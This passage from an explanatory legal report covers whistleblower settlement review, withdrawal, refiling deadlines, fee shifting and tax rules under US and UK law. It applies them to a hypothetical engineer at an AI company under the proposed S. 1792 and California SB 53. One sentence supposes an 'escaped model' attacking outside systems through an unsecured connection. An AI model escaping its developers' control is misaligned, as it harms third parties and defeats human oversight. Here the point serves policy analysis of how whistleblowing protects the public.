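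OSHA won't accept a withdrawal based on a private settlement until it has read the agreement, so the parties can't avoid review by calling the settlement a withdrawal. In *Wampler v. Pullman-Higgins*, the Secretary of Labor rejected a settlement and sent the case back for a hearing, but the employee withdrew the complaint shortly before the hearing. In 1996 the Administrative Review Board asked the department's lawyers to look into the withdrawal, and the U.S. Department of Labor digest suggests that the board suspected a second, hidden settlement.

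If the parties refuse to submit their agreement, OSHA may dismiss the complaint without making findings. It can also continue investigating or, if it already has enough evidence, find that the company broke the law, so the company risks paying for a settlement and still losing the case.

### Macktal and the Comanche Peak nuclear plant

The leading case on settlement approval began in Texas, where Joseph Macktal was an electrician for Brown & Root, a contractor building the Comanche Peak nuclear power plant. Between October 1985 and January 1986 he went to the company's internal safety programme six times. On 2 January 1986, Brown & Root gave him a report on fifteen absences or early departures in the previous year.

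Macktal replied in writing that the company was applying its absence policy more strictly to him because he had identified safety problems. He asked to be "relieved of" his duties until the authorities could resolve the matter. Brown & Root treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site. He complained to the Labor Department a month later, and its investigators made a preliminary finding against him.

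On 18 November 1986, the day the hearing was due, the judge encouraged the two sides to settle, and their lawyers negotiated an oral agreement for $35,000. Macktal received $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000. The Fifth Circuit's *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991) records his claim that his lawyers had threatened to drop him and charge him $12,000 if he refused to settle. He also alleged that he refused to sign the written agreement in January, that the lawyers signed it for him, and that they used it to push him into signing a general release.

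In paragraph 3 of the agreement, which settled a dispute over his job as an electrician, Macktal promised not to appear voluntarily as a witness in any proceeding about the safe operation of the nuclear plant. If someone summoned him, he had to take reasonable steps to resist. His lawyers promised not to call him as a witness or encourage anyone else to do so. The agreement thus kept evidence about the plant from the people deciding whether it was safe.

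The two sides asked the department to dismiss the complaint, and the judge recommended doing so. The Secretary of Labor instead asked to see the agreement. Macktal's original lawyers and Brown & Root refused to hand it over. Macktal, who by then had a new lawyer, supplied a copy and asked the Secretary to reject the agreement.

In November 1989 the Secretary struck out the promise in paragraph 3 as contrary to public policy, approved the rest of the settlement and dismissed the case. Macktal kept his money, but he appealed because he wanted to get out of the settlement entirely.

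In February 1991, the Fifth Circuit rejected Brown & Root's argument that the Secretary had lost authority over the case once both sides asked to dismiss it. Under the nuclear whistleblower statute, the Secretary could order relief, deny the complaint or enter into a settlement, and a private deal didn't remove the case from the department's control.

But the judges also held that the Secretary could not change the settlement alone. It needed the consent of the employee, the company and the Secretary, and removing paragraph 3 changed a material term that the employee and the company had agreed to. The Secretary could approve the settlement as written, reject it, or negotiate changes with both sides. The ruling protects employees as well as companies, since the power to delete terms would also let the Secretary impose a settlement that was worse for the employee.

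Macktal lost his other arguments. The judges held that he couldn't take back his consent while the Secretary was reviewing the agreement. They also accepted the Secretary's view that pressure from his own lawyers didn't cancel his consent. He could replace those lawyers or sue them, and Brown & Root didn't have to bear the risk of the lawyers' alleged misconduct. An employee in this position is bound by a settlement even before the government accepts it.

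The case then went back to the department. Brown & Root argued that paragraph 3 no longer mattered because Macktal had already told the government everything he knew, and the company had given up its right to stop him from speaking to the nuclear regulator. It also pointed out that he had kept the $35,000.

Robert Reich, by then Secretary of Labor, rejected the entire settlement on 13 October 1993. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), he reasoned that the company's concession might not cover other agencies or the other companies named in the agreement. His more important reason was that other whistleblowers might see the approved agreement and conclude that such terms were legitimate. He sent the case back to a judge for further proceedings, almost seven years after it had settled.

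### Bans on silencing terms

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted more quickly. In April 1989 it ordered nuclear operators and their main contractors to review past settlements and tell employees to disregard any restriction on bringing safety concerns to the commission. In 1990 it issued permanent rules, including 10 CFR 50.7(f), which bans settlement terms that would prevent or discourage employees from reporting safety concerns to the commission.

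Individual review is still necessary when there is a general ban. In *Bittner v. Fuel Economy Contracting*, another nuclear case from 1989, the employer argued that the commission's directive already protected the public. The Secretary replied that the Labor Department also needed evidence for its own investigations. The amount of money also mattered to people outside the case, because a poor settlement could discourage other workers from reporting dangers.

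The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bans settlement terms that silence whistleblowers, but it does not review settlements in advance. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) explains that SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the commission's staff. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a person can break the rule, even if the person has not filed a complaint.

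On 22 May 2026 the SEC announced a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, signed separation agreements to receive severance pay, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026). The agreements let them take part in SEC investigations but required them to give up any whistleblower reward. Foot Locker paid a penalty of $148,000, or about $1,000 for each agreement, without admitting the findings.

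Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that this was the first such case under the current SEC chair, Paul Atkins, after many under his predecessor. The SEC doesn't need to show that an agreement silenced anyone. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* describes earlier cases with no evidence that the company had enforced the term or that the term had deterred a whistleblower.

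Like the SEC's reward programme, the rule covers only possible securities violations, so it would not help an engineer who simply wanted to tell a safety agency about the open connection.

### Whether approval is worth the delay

Suppose the company offers the engineer $150,000 for a release that requires silence towards the government, or $100,000 for an ordinary release. The engineer has had no salary for four months and does not want to testify. OSHA refuses to approve the first agreement, which costs the engineer $50,000, or two months' pay. The engineer also has to wait for OSHA's approval, and neither the Sarbanes-Oxley rule nor the aviation rule sets a deadline for it.

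An engineer could fairly object that the government did nothing to prevent the dismissal and is now interfering with the only compensation on offer. Under Section 11(c), the Labor Department can override the employee's choice more directly by accepting a company's reasonable offer even if the employee refuses it. The employee can't then ask OSHA to review the result.

The reply is that other people have a stake in what the engineer knows. If no one else outside the company saw the open connection, the extra $50,000 buys the silence of the only independent witness. The owners of the systems that an escaped model might attack have no part in the negotiation, so a secret agreement may benefit both sides while leaving outsiders at risk.

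This is a strong argument for refusing terms that silence the employee, but a weaker one for reviewing the settlement amount. An engineer with a lawyer can decide better than OSHA whether $100,000 now is worth more than an uncertain judgment in two years. The outcome in *Rivera* suggests that reviewers already leave most such decisions to the employee. Reviewing the amount more closely would make more sense for employees without a lawyer, since they may not know what their claim is worth.

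Much of the delay is also avoidable. A reviewer can quickly check for the usual silencing terms, and a company that wants its release has good reason to accept a correction. A short deadline for approval would preserve the public benefit while shortening the employee's wait. Relying only on a ban, as the SEC does, avoids the wait, but the unlawful term can remain in use until someone notices it, which took years at Foot Locker.

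### What S. 1792 and SB 53 provide

S. 1792 has no rules of its own on withdrawals or settlements. It would use the AIR21 procedure, under which a settlement can end a case at any time before the final order if the employee, the company and the Secretary of Labor all agree to it. The Labor Department would probably write detailed rules for the new statute. It might copy its rules for Sarbanes-Oxley and railway workers, which let an employee withdraw by telephone and have OSHA confirm the withdrawal in writing. That confirmation would be very important for an employee who withdrew in haste.

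The bill's ban on waiving rights does not expressly exempt settlements, so an engineer who regretted settling might argue that the release was void. A court would probably reject that argument if the department had approved the settlement, because the procedure the bill borrows expressly allows settlements.

The two sides could also easily avoid the review after 180 days, when the engineer could move the case to federal court. The parties to an ordinary federal lawsuit can end it by signing a joint notice, without the judge approving the terms. Nuclear complaints before the Labor Department were an exception because the statute required approval, as the Secretary explained in *Hoffman v. Fuel Economy Contracting* in 1989. S. 1792 has no such requirement for cases that have moved to court. A company that wanted an unusually strict secrecy clause could wait for the move and settle there, although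 the ban on waiving rights might make the clause unenforceable.

SB 53 leaves these matters to the California courts from the beginning. An employee who sues can generally drop the case before trial without the judge's consent, and no one checks whether the employer pressured them to. The two sides can also settle privately. SB 53's ban on secrecy contracts would make it unlawful for a settlement to include a covered employee's promise never to contact the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. But no official reads the settlement before the employee signs it, and the company might keep such a promise in its standard agreement until an employee's lawyer objects.

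## Whether a complaint can be brought again

Whether the hypothetical engineer can bring a dropped complaint again depends on how the first case ended, how much time has passed and which law the new claim would use. The engineer might want to try again six months later because a promised reference never came, or because a former colleague found an email in which the manager blames the dismissal on the warning.

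Apart from deadlines, the main obstacle to bringing a complaint again is claim preclusion. Once a court has finally decided a claim on its merits, the employee can't sue the same employer again over the same events, even under a different law that they could have used in the first case. A related rule, issue preclusion, stops the employee from reopening a single question that a court or agency has already decided, such as why the company dismissed them.

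The table gives the usual position under statutes that borrow the AIR21 procedure and allow a move to federal court.

| How the Labor Department case ends | New complaint to the department | Federal court under the same statute | State-law claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal before OSHA's findings | Only within the filing period, and perhaps not then | Doubtful | Usually still possible |
| Findings that nobody objects to | No | No | Possible, but the findings may bind the state court |
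| Approved settlement | No | No | Depends on the release |
| Judge's final dismissal with prejudice | No | No | Often barred |
| Move to federal court | No | Yes, the case continues there | Can usually join the same lawsuit |

### Why "without prejudice" can be worthless

Suppose the company dismissed the hypothetical engineer on 1 March instead of 12 April. With a 90-day limit, the last day to complain to OSHA is 30 May. The engineer files on 15 March.

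If the engineer withdraws on 20 April, 40 days remain to file a new complaint before the time limit ends on 30 May. By 10 June, the limit will have passed 11 days earlier, and a new complaint would be late even if OSHA's letter described the withdrawal as "without prejudice". That phrase doesn't extend the limit, and the weeks the first complaint spent with OSHA still count toward it.

The Secretary of Labor took this view in 1985 in *Nolder v. Raymond Kaiser Engineers*, a nuclear case with a 30-day limit. In *Stites v. Houston Lighting & Power* (1989), a judge therefore concluded that once the time had run out, it made no difference whether a dismissal was with or without prejudice. The Secretary disagreed, according to the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, because a dismissal with prejudice would also have barred a retaliation claim in state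 court over the same facts. A dismissal without prejudice would not let an engineer who withdraws on 10 June file again with the Labor Department, but it could preserve a claim under New York or California law.

Even the April withdrawal carries some risk. In *Brown v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1994), the Secretary wrote that a dismissal without prejudice bars another complaint under the same statute and allows complaints only under other laws. That is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "without prejudice", and in 1999 the Administrative Review Board described a dismissal *with* prejudice as the kind that prevents a second case. Still, the engineer would be wise to ask OSHA in writing, before withdrawing, whether it would accept a new complaint filed by 30 May.

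An employee who has second thoughts should also act before OSHA approves the withdrawal. In *Kamin v. Hunter* (1990), the Secretary of Labor let a group of nuclear workers who had no lawyer take back their request to withdraw.

### When a late complaint still counts

Judges sometimes pause, or "toll," a deadline. They can do this if an employee sent a retaliation complaint to the wrong agency, but a report of wrongdoing is not enough.

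Microsoft dismissed the employee in *Gemoll v. Microsoft* in June 2022. Within 180 days he told the FBI about alleged revenue misreporting, theft of intellectual property and retaliation against whistleblowers, but he didn't complain to OSHA until August 2023. In May 2026 the Administrative Review Board held that his OSHA complaint was too late, because he seemed to have gone to the FBI mainly to report crimes. He hadn't clearly identified to the FBI a protected disclosure of his own, a punishment that followed or a link between the two, and he hadn't asked for his job or lost pay back.

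An engineer who reports the open connection to California's Attorney General and mentions the dismissal only in passing would have the same problem. The report might help make a model safer while the deadline for complaining about the dismissal passes.

A missed deadline doesn't always end a case. In *Walker v. Transport Refrigeration Services* (2025), the Administrative Review Board classed filing deadlines as ordinary procedural rules that don't limit the department's power to hear a case. A company that doesn't object to a late filing in time may therefore lose that defense.

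### Findings that nobody challenges

OSHA's findings become final if the employee does not object within 30 days or withdraws an objection. In *Sabin v. Yellow Freight System* (2005), a trucking case in the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ STAA Whistleblower Digest*, the board explained that the employee could not file again with the department on the same facts.

Once the deadline for requesting a hearing has passed, it makes little difference whether a judge dismisses a case with or without prejudice. In a 2011 nuclear case, a complainant who had asked to withdraw objected that the judge had dismissed the case with prejudice. The board replied that the 30 days for requesting a hearing had passed, so OSHA's decision was final either way.

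The 30 days run from receipt of OSHA's findings, which OSHA may be unable to prove. In *Rashad v. Ryder Integrated Logistics*, OSHA issued findings against a truck driver in October 2021. He rang in January 2025 to say they had never arrived, and OSHA admitted it couldn't show that they had. A judge rejected his objection as more than three years late, but in August 2025 the Administrative Review Board told the judge to reconsider the evidence. The driver could still lose if he took too long to ask about his case and the delay harmed the company's defence.

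An unchallenged OSHA finding can also defeat a claim in state court. Kevin Murray, an auditor at Alaska Airlines, complained under AIR21 that the airline had punished him for reporting safety problems. OSHA found no link between his reports and the loss of his job. Murray then sued under California law. In *Murray v. Alaska Airlines* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that OSHA's finding bound him because he could have had a full hearing but chose not to request one.

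If S. 1792 becomes law, the same rule could apply to the invented engineer in San Francisco. If OSHA rejected the federal complaint after a short investigation, and the engineer ignored the rejection letter because a lawsuit under SB 53 seemed more promising, the engineer could lose the lawsuit too. Objecting within the 30 days would be safer, even if the engineer later prefers to be in court.

An employee who withdraws an objection to OSHA's findings can ask the Labor Department judge to protect state claims. In *Stavrulakis v. Forest City Enterprises*, a 2005 case in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest*, a judge agreed to a dismissal "without prejudice" to such claims. But OSHA's findings still became final, so a California court might follow *Murray* anyway.

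### After a settlement or a judge's dismissal

An employee who settles usually gives up the complaint for good, even if the two sides later disagree over the terms. In *Balasubramanian v. New Town Public Schools*, a dispute over a visa worker's wages, the worker argued that the employer hadn't fully performed their agreement and asked for the dismissal to be changed to one without prejudice. In May 2026 the board refused, because the agreement called for dismissal with prejudice and the board has no power to enforce contracts.

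Misunderstanding the term "dismissal with prejudice" is a weak ground for reopening a complaint. A University of Pennsylvania employee with a PhD tried to undo such a dismissal about ten months after it became final, saying his lawyer hadn't explained it properly. The lawyer had told him it meant he couldn't bring the complaint again, and the Secretary of Labor thought that explanation was clear enough.

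Judges can also dismiss a complaint with prejudice because the employee ignored their orders, without deciding whether the company retaliated. In September 2025 the Administrative Review Board upheld such a dismissal in *Auguste v. Safe Tech USA*, an AIR21 case in which the employee hadn't complied with orders to provide evidence. In July 2025 the board had set aside a similar dismissal in *Keller v. Pittsburgh Baptist Church* because the judge hadn't explained why such an extreme sanction was necessary. An engineer without a lawyer is probably at particular risk, since missing a demand for documents can permanently end even a good case.

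### Moving to federal court: *Singh v. Intel*

The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects people who report crimes such as price-fixing. Like S. 1792, it borrows the AIR21 procedure and allows a move to federal court after 180 days. A dispute between an employee named Singh and Intel shows how an employee can make that move without meaning to leave the Labor Department:

| Date | Day | Event |
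|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2024 | 0 | Singh complains to OSHA, which later dismisses the complaint; he asks for a hearing |
| 15 January 2025 | 175 | In a separate federal lawsuit against Intel, he cites the antitrust law in a motion for $4,000 a month until he receives $4.5 billion in damages |
| 20 January 2025 | 180 | The waiting period ends |
| 5 February 2025 | 196 | After the court refuses the motion and tells him to amend his lawsuit if he wants to use that law, he does so |
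| 17 February 2025 | 208 | He tells the Labor Department judge |
| 20 February 2025 | 211 | The judge dismisses the department's case |

Singh appealed, arguing that the department should keep the case because OSHA had investigated it. On 29 August 2025 the Administrative Review Board upheld the dismissal. OSHA had finished investigating before he made his antitrust claim in court, and he had ended the department's authority over the case by claiming damages there after day 180.

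The dismissal did not decide whether Intel had retaliated, and the claim could continue in court. But an employee who moves a case to court can't expect the department to take it back if the court turns out to be slower, more expensive or less sympathetic. The engineer should therefore be careful about adding a federal retaliation claim to an existing lawsuit just to put pressure on the company.

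Only an actual court filing has this effect. In *Oyola v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority*, a judge dismissed a transit worker's complaint with prejudice so that he could go to court, although he had said he wanted to stay with the department. He hadn't filed a lawsuit, and in May 2026 the board sent the case back to the judge. An employee who plans to sue must still meet the department's deadlines. In *States v. Fluor* (2006), a judge dismissed the complaint of a man who kept writing that he was about to sue.

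The right to move the case to court also ends once the department reaches a final decision, even if 180 days have passed. OSHA takes this position in its antitrust rule in the Federal Register (2023), reasoning that Congress meant the move to help people still waiting for a decision. If OSHA's findings against the engineer became final on day 150 because nobody objected, the engineer couldn't go to court by waiting another 30 days.

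### The time limits in S. 1792

S. 1792 sets three time limits, all on lawsuits. An employee may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after they knew, or should have known, the important facts. Nobody may sue more than ten years after the retaliation under any circumstances.

None of these time limits replaces the 90-day limit for complaining to the Labor Department. An employee can't skip that complaint and go straight to court, because the 180-day wait before a lawsuit runs from "the filing of a complaint" with the department, according to the text published by the US Congress. An engineer who does nothing for a year would have no claim under the bill, even though five of the six years would remain.

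A lawyer for that engineer could try two arguments. One is that the bill borrows AIR21's "rules and procedures" but not its deadline. This argument is weak because the deadline is in the subsection that the bill borrows, and the bill's only exceptions concern whom the department must notify and what an employee can win. Congress has set a longer period when it wanted one, such as the 180 days in the antitrust law. OSHA lists a 90-day filing limit for the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which, like S. 1792, doubles back pay and lets an employee move the case to court after 180 days.

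The better reading is that the 90-day deadline applies, because the bill requires the employee to file "in accordance with" the AIR21 procedure. The other argument is that a late complaint is still a complaint, so the engineer could file one after a year, wait 180 days and sue. However, OSHA could reject the late complaint within weeks, and if the engineer kept it open by objecting, the company would raise the missed deadline again in court.

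Someone relying on Legal 500, which reports only the six-year limit, could miss the real deadline by years.

Six years would be too long to wait even for most lawsuits, because the bill bars a lawsuit once either the six-year or the three-year limit has passed. The engineer knows about the warning and the dismissal from the first day, so the company would say that the time to sue ends after three years. The engineer could reply that the important facts include the manager's motive, which might come to light later.

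The six-year limit matters more for hidden retaliation. Suppose the company secretly blacklists the engineer, who finds out four years later. The engineer would probably have 90 days from then to complain to OSHA, and would then have to wait another 180 days before suing, but still sue before the end of the sixth year. The ten-year limit adds almost nothing unless a court pauses the six-year one, for example because the company concealed what it had done.

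The drafters seem to have taken these limits from Dodd-Frank, which has nearly identical wording but lets employees sue without complaining to the department first. Under S. 1792, an employee who waits for the department to decide could run out of time to sue. If a case takes 40 months, as the department's own forecasts and targets suggest, the three-year limit would expire while the case was still pending. Congress could prevent much of this confusion by writing the department's deadline into the bill, ideally as 180 days.

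The bill also leaves unclear whether an employee who withdraws a complaint can still sue once 180 days have passed without a final decision. An engineer who filed on 15 March and withdrew on 10 June could argue that the department had issued no final decision by 11 September, day 180, so the engineer could now sue. This fits the bill's wording, but a judge would probably reject it because the engineer had ended the case that the department was supposedly too slow to decide.

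### Dropping a federal lawsuit

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs withdrawal once a case is in federal court. Until the company files an answer or asks for summary judgment (a decision without a trial), the employee can drop the case by filing a notice. After that, the employee needs either the agreement of everyone in the case or a judge's order. Unless the notice, agreement or order provides otherwise, the dismissal is without prejudice, which means it does not itself prevent the employee from suing again.

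If an employee has already dropped the same claim in any federal or state court, dropping it again by notice counts as a decision on the merits, and they cannot bring it a third time.

Under Rule 41(d), the judge can order an employee who drops a case and sues again to pay the costs of the first case, and can halt the new one until they do. Federal courts disagree about whether those costs include lawyers' fees.

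Judges can set conditions when they allow an employee to drop a case. In *Jones v. Smartvideo Technologies* (2007), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the court let the employee withdraw without prejudice, but if he sued again, he would first have to pay what the company had spent preparing to question him under oath. He had ten days to decide to continue the case instead.

The Labor Department used to apply Rule 41 to nuclear and environmental complaints, and those cases show how judges assess conditions on withdrawal. In *Nolder*, the employer wanted the employee to pay $58,460 in legal fees before taking the case to state court. The judge recommended far less, since most of the legal work would also be useful in state court and the employer couldn't have recovered its fees even if it had won.

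An employee who waits too long to withdraw may have to accept a dismissal with prejudice. In *Saporito v. FedEx Kinko's* (2008), an environmental case, the employee said he was withdrawing because he couldn't afford a lawyer. The board upheld a dismissal with prejudice because the company had already spent money on its defence, he had been slow to respond, and he was facing a possible defeat. An engineer who is running out of money therefore has reason to decide early whether to continue.

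A federal judge can sometimes reopen a case that the employee dropped. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in *Waetzig v. Halliburton* (2025), the case of a man who dropped an age discrimination lawsuit to go to arbitration and then lost the arbitration. The employee needs a recognised reason, such as a mistake or newly discovered evidence, and must ask the judge within a year if relying on either of those two.

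### Keeping state claims alive

State deadlines are usually longer than AIR21's 90 days. New York allows two years to sue under section 740, and California generally allows three under section 1102.5. The engineer who withdrew the Labor Department complaint on 10 June would still have plenty of time to sue under either law, if it covered the warning.

An engineer who moves a federal complaint to court should normally include the state claims in the same lawsuit. If the lawsuit includes only the federal claim and the court decides it, claim preclusion will probably prevent a second lawsuit about the same dismissal under state law. If the lawsuit includes both and the judge rejects the federal claim early and declines to decide the state claims, federal law gives the engineer at least 30 days to take them to a state court.

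### Federal employees and British workers

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from US government employees, including whistleblowers. A clear and voluntary withdrawal ordinarily ends an appeal there permanently. The board won't reopen it just because the employee regrets withdrawing, but it may if someone misled them or important new evidence appears. An employee who only needs more time can ask for a dismissal without prejudice to refiling. The judge then sets a date for the appeal to resume, so it isn't rejected for missing the original deadline.

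In Great Britain, a worker can withdraw a claim from an employment tribunal without permission, but the tribunal will normally issue a judgment dismissing it, which prevents the worker from bringing the same or substantially the same complaint against that employer again. The worker can keep the right to claim again by asking to do so when withdrawing, if the tribunal accepts that they have a legitimate reason. The tribunal can also decline to issue the judgment if dismissing the claim would be unjust.

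A British worker therefore has to think about a second claim when withdrawing the first, whereas an American employee may discover the problem only when OSHA rejects the new complaint as late. British workers also face a deadline, which reserving the right to claim again doesn't extend. It has traditionally been three months for whistleblowers, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six.

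The reservation is most useful for a claim that belongs in another court. Suppose an engineer in London is owed £200,000 in shares and has claimed them in the tribunal. Tribunals can award at most £25,000 for breach of contract, so the engineer could withdraw that part of the claim, reserve the right to sue and take it to the civil courts. The time limit there is six years in England and Wales.

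## Who pays the lawyers and the costs

The London engineer who takes a share claim from the tribunal to the civil courts also changes who will pay the lawyers. Each side in an employment tribunal normally pays its own, but the loser in the civil courts usually pays most of the winner's bill. Legal systems use four basic designs:

- Each side pays its own lawyers, as under the American rule.
- Normally, only a losing employer pays for both sides. Most US whistleblower statutes use this one-way fee-shifting.
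- The loser pays for both sides, as in the English civil courts.
- The public pays, through legal aid or through government lawyers who argue the case, as in trucking and section 11(c) complaints.

Court costs, such as filing fees, transcripts and witness expenses, are separate from lawyers' fees. Even under the American rule, the loser of a federal lawsuit generally pays the winner's court costs. If the company's lawyers question several witnesses under oath before trial, the transcripts can cost thousands of dollars. An engineer who keeps the complaint at the Labor Department instead of suing in federal court avoids the risk of having to pay the company's costs.

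### The aviation rule and its $1,000 cap

The U.S. Congress' *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (AIR21) requires an employer that loses to pay all the costs and expenses that the employee reasonably incurred in bringing the complaint, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. The employee has to ask for them, which someone without a lawyer might not know. OSHA's interim rules didn't make the award mandatory, but OSHA changed them after the flight attendants' union objected.

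An employee who loses owes the employer nothing unless the complaint was frivolous or brought in bad faith. In that case, the Labor Department may award the employer a reasonable lawyer's fee of up to $1,000.

OSHA's investigators can't impose this charge. The interim rules would have let them, but OSHA removed that power after objections and left the decision to administrative law judges and the Administrative Review Board. A company has 30 days from receiving OSHA's findings to ask a judge for the money. It can do so even if OSHA dismissed the complaint and the employee accepted the result, so employees who think the case is over might still face a request for $1,000.

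This rule poses little risk to the hypothetical engineer. A written warning followed by dismissal six weeks later gives the complaint a reasonable basis, even if the company later proves it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

The $1,000 cap doesn't cover every dispute under AIR21. If a company ignores an order that an employee has won, the employee can ask a federal court to enforce it. The court may then award litigation costs, including lawyers' fees, to "any party" when it considers that appropriate, with no maximum. An employee who sues over an order the company has already obeyed could therefore owe far more.

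### How the main rules compare

| Law | What a winning employee can recover | When a losing employee may owe the employer's legal fees | Cap on those fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21, at the Labor Department | "all costs and expenses (including attorneys' and expert witness fees)" reasonably incurred | Complaint "frivolous" or brought "in bad faith" | $1,000 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | "litigation costs, expert witness fees, and reasonable attorney fees" | As under AIR21 at the Labor Department; no provision for court | $1,000 at the Labor Department |
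| Dodd-Frank | "litigation costs, expert witness fees, and reasonable attorneys' fees" | No provision | None stated |
| S. 1792 (not in force) | The same items as Dodd-Frank, as part of compensatory damages | As under AIR21 at the Labor Department; no provision for court | $1,000 at the Labor Department |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | "reasonable attorney's fees" | No provision | None stated |
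| California SB 53 | "reasonable attorney's fees" | No provision | None stated |
| New York Labor Law 740 | "reasonable costs, disbursements, and attorney's fees" | Action "without basis in law or in fact" | None |
| Federal job discrimination law (the *Christiansburg* test) | "a reasonable attorney's fee" | Claim "frivolous, unreasonable, or without foundation" | None |
| UK employment tribunals | Costs, if the employer behaved unreasonably or had no reasonable prospect of success | The same test, applied to the employee | £20,000 without a detailed assessment |

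Where a statute has no provision for the employer's fees, courts can still punish people who abuse the legal process.

Whistleblowers who win under California's section 1102.5 have been able to recover their lawyers' fees only since AB 1947, which the governor signed in 2020. *California SB 53* (2025) has an almost identical fee clause. Both clauses allow the judge to award fees but don't require it, and neither mentions experts. California courts don't normally make a losing party pay for the other side's experts unless a statute expressly allows it. An engineer who wins under SB 53 could therefore still have to pay the specialist who explained to the jury what an isolated test environment is. AIR21 and S. 1792 would cover that cost.

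New York law is more favorable to employers. Under section 740, as published by the New York State Senate, a judge may order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees and court costs if the lawsuit had no basis in law or fact. New York Appellate Digest's *Although Plaintiff Lost Her Labor Law 740 Wrongful Termination Trial* (2018) describes the case of a hospital employee who had complained about sterility problems in an operating room. She lost at trial, and the judge ordered her to pay the hospital's legal fees. An appeal court cancelled that order because her claim had not been baseless. According to the decision published by New York Courts, the appeal court agreed that she should lose the case because the hospital had dismissed her over repeated conflicts with other staff.

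The appeal court's decision should reassure the hypothetical engineer that losing a trial doesn't by itself make a claim baseless. But the employee in that case had to win an appeal to avoid paying the bill, and until then she faced a debt with no fixed maximum.

The federal test comes from *Christiansburg Garment v. EEOC* (1978). Federal discrimination law lets a judge award fees to the "prevailing party", which could mean either side. The US Supreme Court decided that a winning employee should ordinarily get fees, but that a winning employer should get them only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation. The employer does not have to show that the employee acted in bad faith. The Court also warned judges not to assume that a claim was unreasonable just because it failed.

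In *Fox v. Vice* (2011) the court added that when a suit mixes sound and frivolous claims, the defendant can recover only the fees it wouldn't have paid without the frivolous ones. If the engineer added a frivolous claim to a sound retaliation case, the company couldn't recover fees for interviewing witnesses it would have interviewed anyway.

British tribunals can make a costs order against either side for behaving vexatiously or unreasonably, or for pursuing a claim or defence with no reasonable prospect of success. Even then, an order isn't automatic, and the tribunal can consider what the person can afford. It can also require a deposit of up to £1,000 for each weak allegation as a condition of continuing with it. The worker then learns early that a judge doubts the claim and can drop it before costs rise.

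### How a judge calculates the fee

US judges usually multiply the hours a lawyer reasonably spent on a case by a reasonable hourly rate for that kind of work in the area. The result is called the lodestar. If the engineer's lawyer reasonably spent 500 hours and the reasonable rate was $400, the lodestar would be $200,000.

A judge can remove hours that the lawyer didn't record properly or spent on separate claims that failed. If the engineer sued over both the dismissal and an unrelated bonus, and won only on the dismissal, the company wouldn't have to pay for the lawyer's work on the bonus claim. Under *Hensley v. Eckerhart* (1983), the judge can also reduce the fee if the client won only part of what they wanted.

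The fee can be larger than the employee's award. In *Murray v. UBS Securities*, the jury awarded the whistleblower about $900,000, and the judge added about $1.77 million in legal fees and costs. In February 2025 an appeals court set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial. Because a fee award depends on the verdict, a lawyer can win at trial and still wait years to be paid, or never be paid.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), federal judges can't raise the lodestar to compensate a lawyer for the risk of earning nothing, but California judges can. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a guide from a law firm that represents employers, cites an employment case with several plaintiffs in which an appeal court upheld a multiplier of 1.75. With that multiplier, the engineer's lawyer would receive $350,000 for the same 500 hours. One engineer's case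 might not justify so large an increase, but the possibility makes a California claim more attractive to a lawyer.

### When a case settles

An employee can receive a large settlement without having "prevailed" for the purpose of a fee award. In *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), a care home sued over a state safety rule, and the state then repealed the rule. The Supreme Court held that the home couldn't recover its legal fees because no judge had ordered the change. A judgment in the employee's favor, or a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, normally counts as prevailing, but a private settlement does not.

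The engineer therefore has to negotiate the fee as part of the settlement. If the company offers $200,000 and the agreement doesn't mention fees, the lawyer's fee will normally come out of that sum. The same is usually true at the Labor Department, because the department awards fees under AIR21 when it issues an order finding that the employer broke the law, and a settlement ordinarily contains no such finding.

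A company can exploit this by offering the employee a good payment on condition that nobody claims legal fees. The Supreme Court allowed such offers in a civil rights case, *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986). The lawyer must put the client's interests first, even if that means working for nothing. Many lawyers protect themselves with a written agreement that gives them a share of any settlement.

Refusing a settlement offer can also be expensive. In California, an employee who turns down a company's formal offer and then does worse at trial can't recover legal fees or other costs incurred after the offer, and must pay the company's court costs from that point on. In *Madrigal v. Hyundai Motor America* (2025), the state's supreme court applied this rule to a case that settled before trial. Suppose the engineer rejects a formal offer of $300,000 and settles for $250,000 a year later. Unless the settlement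 deals with costs, the engineer could lose the right to recover that year's legal fees.

### How the tax system treats fees

An employee can owe income tax on money that goes straight to their lawyer. In *Commissioner v. Banks* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a client's income generally includes the lawyer's share of an award. If an employee wins $600,000 and the company also pays their $200,000 legal fee, the employee may have to report $800,000 as income.

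Congress had largely solved this problem the year before by letting employees deduct legal fees in whistleblower and other employment cases before calculating taxable income. The deduction would bring the engineer's taxable income back to $600,000, but it can't exceed the income from the case in the same tax year.

That limit hurts people who pay their lawyer by the hour. If the engineer pays $80,000 in 2027 and wins in 2029, they can't deduct that payment because the case produced no income in 2027. An engineer who pays the lawyer only when the case ends can deduct the entire fee. The difference could be tens of thousands of dollars, so it is sensible to ask about tax before signing a fee agreement.

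### What S. 1792 leaves unclear

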